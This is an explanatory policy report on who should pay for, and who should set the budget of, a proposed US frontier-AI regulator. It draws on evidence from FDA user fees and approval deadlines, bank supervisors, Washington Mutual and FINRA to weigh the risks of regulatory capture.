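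Hassabis told Axios he hoped the new body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Officials drafted an executive order to create it, but The Information reported that the order had stalled by late August (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In early October, Bessent said that "the people at the labs" had to accept responsibility (The Straits Times, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*).

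By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were developing a standards body of their own, as OpenAI confirmed in mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

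A purely private body may also run into competition law. Hassabis suggested that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown in development, and rivals who agree to slow down risk being accused of running a cartel. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reports that even an industry-only body would need legislation, partly for this reason. It also quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objecting to a small group of AI companies setting the rules for everyone.

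Without a law, the companies are also free to quit. A laboratory that left the planned authority would lose some goodwill, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA generally can't keep selling securities to the public.

### Licences, charters and private overseers

ControlAI campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the Commerce Department's testing office, then called the AI Safety Institute, into an independent agency run by a bipartisan commission. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The largest data centres would also need licences, as would businesses that build on licensed models. Fees from the regulated firms could fund the agency, but ControlAI does not suggest an amount or a formula.

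Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed a framework modelled on the chartering of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1bn or more would need the approval of Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new authority funded by charter fees. Charters would need renewal every ten years.

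In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a voluntary bargain. Government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. The private bodies would compete partly on cost, so developers would presumably pay them. California's SB 813 creates a similar class of private verifiers, and an early version of the bill also offered developers some protection from lawsuits.

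Mark Thomas offers the most detailed financial plan in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Under his plan, a private regulator would write its own budget, subject to approval by its government supervisor. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the regulator, and Congress would set the levy's minimum and maximum rates as a share of spending on computing.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who sets the budget | Who can walk away | Position in early December 2026 |
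|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent's plan | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Draft order stalled |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Not specified | Any developer at first; later, only by staying out of the US market | Not adopted |
| The laboratories' own authority | Presumably its founders | Presumably its founders | Any of them | Planned |
| ControlAI's agency | Licensed firms | Not specified | Nobody above the thresholds | Campaign proposal |
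| Jayapal's charter authority | Chartered companies | Not specified | No AI company | Framework, not a bill |
| Ball's private overseers | Presumably the developers they certify | Presumably each overseer | Any developer, by giving up its legal protection | Partly reflected in SB 813 |
| Thomas's private regulator | Sellers of computing power | The regulator, with its supervisor's approval | No frontier developer | Academic proposal |

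Most of the proposals don't specify how the regulator's budget would be set, although a regulator can become weak without any change to its rules. If member firms approve its spending each year, they can refuse to fund a second testing team without having to argue that a particular test is unnecessary.

Any compulsory fee needs a statute. Democrats take control of Congress in January and may try to pass stricter rules, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts they will struggle because Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

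### What drug companies got for their fees

The FDA is the best-documented case of a regulator funded by the firms whose products it judges. Its record is more mixed than ControlAI suggests when it calls the agency's system a "proven approach to industry partnership".

Before the FDA charged fees, companies often waited two years or more for a decision on a new drug. The FDA accepted performance targets in return for the fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. By 1997 it was to complete 90% of standard reviews within twelve months and 90% of priority reviews, which are for drugs promising a major advance, within six months. A review counts as complete whether the FDA approves or refuses the drug. Later agreements cut the standard target to ten months.

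In the first year of the FDA's drug fees, a company paid $100,000 to submit a full application. By fiscal year 2026 the charge had risen to about $4.7m, on top of an annual fee of over $400,000 for each approved product. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs.

The law contains two useful protections. It sets total fee revenue by formula, so approving one more product spreads the same amount across more products instead of bringing the agency more money. It also allows the FDA to collect fees only if Congress provides a minimum amount of public money, which stops legislators from replacing public funding with fees.

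The FDA is exposed to industry pressure mainly because the law authorizing its fees expires every five years. The agency negotiates the next package of fees and targets with industry representatives, and Congress then has to pass it. The current law expires in September 2027. If it lapses, the agency could no longer pay many of its reviewers, and companies would wait longer for decisions. But the companies get to negotiate over their regulator's salaries, which few regulated industries can do.

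These negotiations have influenced which work gets done. For the first ten years, the fees paid for reviewing new drugs but not for monitoring drugs already on sale, though patients might have valued the monitoring as much. An AI regulator funded to test models before release could likewise have plenty of staff for that testing and few to monitor the models afterwards.

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons had risen slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after.

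### Approvals just before the deadline

That comparison could hide a problem with particular decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined the timing of FDA drug approvals as well as their speed. The targets had made approvals bunch together in the last weeks before a deadline. The researchers compared the odds of later safety problems for drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with the odds for drugs approved at other times.

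| Later event | Odds ratio, as first published | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved near a deadline were withdrawn. The interval would be wide, from 2.6% to 36%, because withdrawals are so rare that a few drugs make a large difference.

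FDA staff challenged the data in a letter to the journal that July. The researchers corrected errors and published new estimates, but maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline still had more safety problems. The corrected figures should replace those in the table, which matter mainly because people still quote them. The result also proved sensitive to how individual drugs were classified.

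*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, used richer data and again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before deadlines. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion. By contrast, *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008), by Grabowski and Wang, found no significant link between faster reviews and serious side effects.

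The deadline may not have caused the problems, since hard cases may take longer and so end up close to it. This explanation is reasonable, but some difficult reviews also run past the deadline, and those drugs were in the comparison group. The evidence for some deadline effect is fairly good, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

The research measures the effect of deadlines and provides little evidence on whether industry funding makes officials lenient. A legislature can adopt either deadlines or industry funding without the other. OpenAI's plan for federal testing has a deadline but relies on Congress for money, while Hassabis's plan combines industry money with a window of up to 30 days. If that window became fixed, testers with an ambiguous result on day 28 would be under the same pressure as an FDA reviewer in the final week before a deadline.

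### Banks that choose their supervisor

Ball's overseers would compete for developers, as American bank supervisors have long competed for banks. A bank can choose a national charter, overseen by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or a state charter, overseen by state officials and a federal agency. The Comptroller and most state supervisors are funded by assessments on the banks they oversee, so a supervisor loses income when a bank switches to a charter it doesn't oversee.

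*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares state and federal examiners, who take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. They apply the same rules and rate each bank on the same scale, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Because banks do not control the schedule, weak banks cannot distort the comparison by seeking out lenient supervisors.

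Federal examiners lowered the ratings of the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who reversed some of these downgrades at their next visit. Under federal examiners, banks reported worse loans and lower profits and held more capital, which suggests that they had been overstating their financial health to state examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and banks were less likely to repay government aid.

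The study found that state examiners gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. It found no support for the idea that they were hoping for jobs at the banks, and it did not isolate the effect of fees. A state official might go easy on a bank because local businesses depend on its loans. A state that depended on a few AI companies for jobs and tax revenue could have the same motive even if it charged them no fees.

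Evidence on banks that changed supervisors is closer to Ball's proposal. In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, Rezende (2014) found that banks tended to receive better ratings after switching, and then failed more often than other banks with the same ratings. The new supervisor was probably too generous.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, shows the risk of a regulator relying too heavily on one firm's fees. Washington Mutual, the largest firm it supervised, provided between 12% and 15% of its revenue, according to a 2011 report by the Senate's investigations subcommittee. Examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years, but the office rarely forced the bank to correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. The mortgage lender Countrywide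 had also moved its bank to the office's supervision in 2007. Congress abolished the office in 2010 and generally barred banks facing serious enforcement orders from switching charters.

Nobody can say how much the fees contributed to what went wrong at Washington Mutual. The Office of Thrift Supervision had also been told to reduce regulatory burdens, and its senior officials believed in deferring to management. Still, it would be hard to design an AI regulator that was funded by fewer than ten firms and depended less on any one of them than the office did on Washington Mutual.

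Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The bank study suggests another, which is to have a government examiner do every second examination. Private overseers could keep their clients and their expertise, and a persistent gap between their findings and the government's would reveal a lenient overseer.

### The record of FINRA

FINRA does not compete with other overseers for members because brokers generally have no other regulator of its kind to join. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single payer should matter as much as Washington Mutual did. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. FINRA's rules need SEC approval, and the SEC can change them. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The board controls FINRA's budget, but FINRA must file changes to its fees with the SEC, which can suspend them.

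According to Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a newsletter critical of Hassabis's plan, FINRA received $958.8m in regulatory revenue from its members in 2024 and another $66m in fines, which it has a policy of not using for salaries. A regulator that kept its fines would have a reason to punish too much, as well as a reason to go easy on firms that might leave.

FINRA's critics mostly accuse it of leniency. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes complaints from Senator Elizabeth Warren that it favours the brokers who fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA did not apply its new "restricted" label to any firm in the first year it could do so, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers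 who bring cases against brokers, so it has an interest in the result, but it used public records that others can check.

Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013. FINRA had sanctioned only eighteen investment bankers, none for work on public-company mergers or registered share offerings, which are some of the most lucrative and complicated jobs in finance. Bankers may have behaved well in these jobs, or the SEC may have dealt with misconduct itself, but zero sanctions for this work in six years is surprising either way.

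Some critics also consider FINRA too powerful. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) summarises an argument for abolishing it, which describes such bodies as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't exercise that much government power unsupervised. An AI authority with no government supervisor would be in an even weaker position. It could publish a standard and criticise a member, but it could not lawfully keep a model off the market.

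FINRA's record therefore gives some support to both sides. FINRA can pay for a large staff, and thousands of firms obey its rules. But it seems to have been least active where the work was most specialised and the firms most powerful, and an AI regulator would always face those conditions.

### The case for charging developers

Public funding also has a poor record. The federal office that tests AI models receives about $10m a year, enough to hire ten good AI engineers at Thomas's benchmark salary of $1m. Thomas doubts that Congress will ever pay civil servants that much, but notes that it has repeatedly allowed private regulators to do so. A budget of $200m would pay for 200 engineers. That is less than 0.03% of the roughly $725bn that the four largest cloud companies plan to spend on capital this year, according to Tech Trenches.

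Fees can also protect a regulator from political changes. Legislators who dislike an agency's decisions can cut its appropriation without repealing the law it enforces, and new agencies with few supporters are especially vulnerable. Thomas adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so independence is easier to preserve on the board of a private body. But a fee protects a budget only as far as the statute allows. During the 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19, the FDA kept reviewing drugs with fees it had already collected but could not accept new applications that required a fee, because its authority to charge depended on an appropriation.

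The third argument concerns fairness. Developers profit from models that need inspection, and if taxpayers fund the inspections, the price of the models doesn't include their full cost. A charge proportional to risk would also give developers a reason to build models that are cheaper to check. Most proposed fees depend on revenue, users or computing power, so they would provide only a weak incentive to do this.

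Opponents accept the need for expertise but would pay for it differently. Tech Trenches calls for public funding, independent testing from the first day and a legal threshold for which models need review. It argues that engineers would take the job if the public paid enough, and that "expertise can be bought without being borrowed." Some engineers probably would take the job, but paying them would require the appropriation that Thomas considers politically impossible.

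Fees may also protect established companies. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that create a "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A flat fee would help protect large developers, as the comparison of small and large developers under New York's law showed, but a fee based on revenue would mostly avoid this. The cost of preparing for tests is harder to adjust to a developer's size, because a small developer needs nearly as much documentation as a large one.

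### Fixing the amount and deciding who receives it

A fee set in law gives companies fewer chances to bargain, but it can become too small as the work grows, and Europe's experience shows that companies may challenge even a detailed formula in court every year. Regular renegotiation keeps the amount realistic but lets companies ask for something in return each time. Thomas's upper and lower limits are a sensible compromise because the regulator could expand within them without asking Congress, and the industry could not push the budget below the lower limit. Renewal might still be useful if legislators reviewed the amount separately from the testing deadlines.

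Fees can go through the Treasury instead of straight to the regulator. The SEC charges a small fee on sales of securities, but Congress decides each year how much the SEC may spend, and the fee is adjusted to match. The industry therefore pays without gaining influence over the budget. But the SEC gains little independence from Congress, which can still punish it. Paying the regulator directly protects it from hostile legislators, while routing the money through the Treasury makes it less dependent on the firms. The better choice depends on whether politicians or developers are more likely to cause trouble, and in the United States in 2026 there is reason to worry about both.

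A compulsory charge on every developer is safer than letting each choose and pay its own overseer, because developers cannot threaten to take their business elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the White House accord's approach of letting developers choose auditors who need no government licence, on the grounds that licensing can slow innovation. Competition could improve testing methods when nobody yet knows which work best. But an overseer that the developer chooses and pays faces the same pressure to be lenient as an auditor in Illinois.

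### A budget with six payers

A regulator funded by a compulsory fee still depends financially on each firm if only a few pay it. Suppose six developers contribute equally to an AI regulator's $30m budget. If one moves abroad, merges with a rival or stops training frontier models, the regulator loses $5m, enough to employ twenty people at $250,000 each. A decision with a 10% chance of driving one developer away would therefore cost the regulator 1.7% of its budget on average, compared with 0.003% if 3,000 firms paid equally.

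Redistribution of the kind used in Europe would remove this loss, because the other five developers would cover the shortfall. Google's objection is understandable from a payer's point of view, but redistribution prevents any single company from threatening the regulator's income by leaving. A reserve of $10m would give further protection, since it would cover one missing payer for two years, long enough to change the formula.

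Redistribution can't protect a regulator from all six developers acting together, or from an industry downturn. The companies could pay late, challenge their bills at the same time or ask Congress to lower the rate. A law could require payment in advance and let the regulator keep the money during any lawsuit, as the European court allowed. It would be harder to prevent the six from lobbying together, since such a small industry can organise easily.

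Thomas's levy on computing power is meant to weaken this influence by spreading the cost to other users, including businesses that run foreign and open-weight models on American computers. It would do this less well than it appears to, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of the computing power and also develop models or have invested in companies that do. They could pass the cost to customers, but they would still pay the levy directly and have the strongest interest in its rate.

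American audit regulation has a broader funding base. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect audit firms, which had previously regulated themselves. The thousands of listed companies that buy audits provide most of its money, in proportion to their market value, and the SEC approves its budget. An AI equivalent could charge large businesses that buy access to frontier models. Collecting from thousands of customers would be more work than billing six developers, and the developers would have to report who those customers were.
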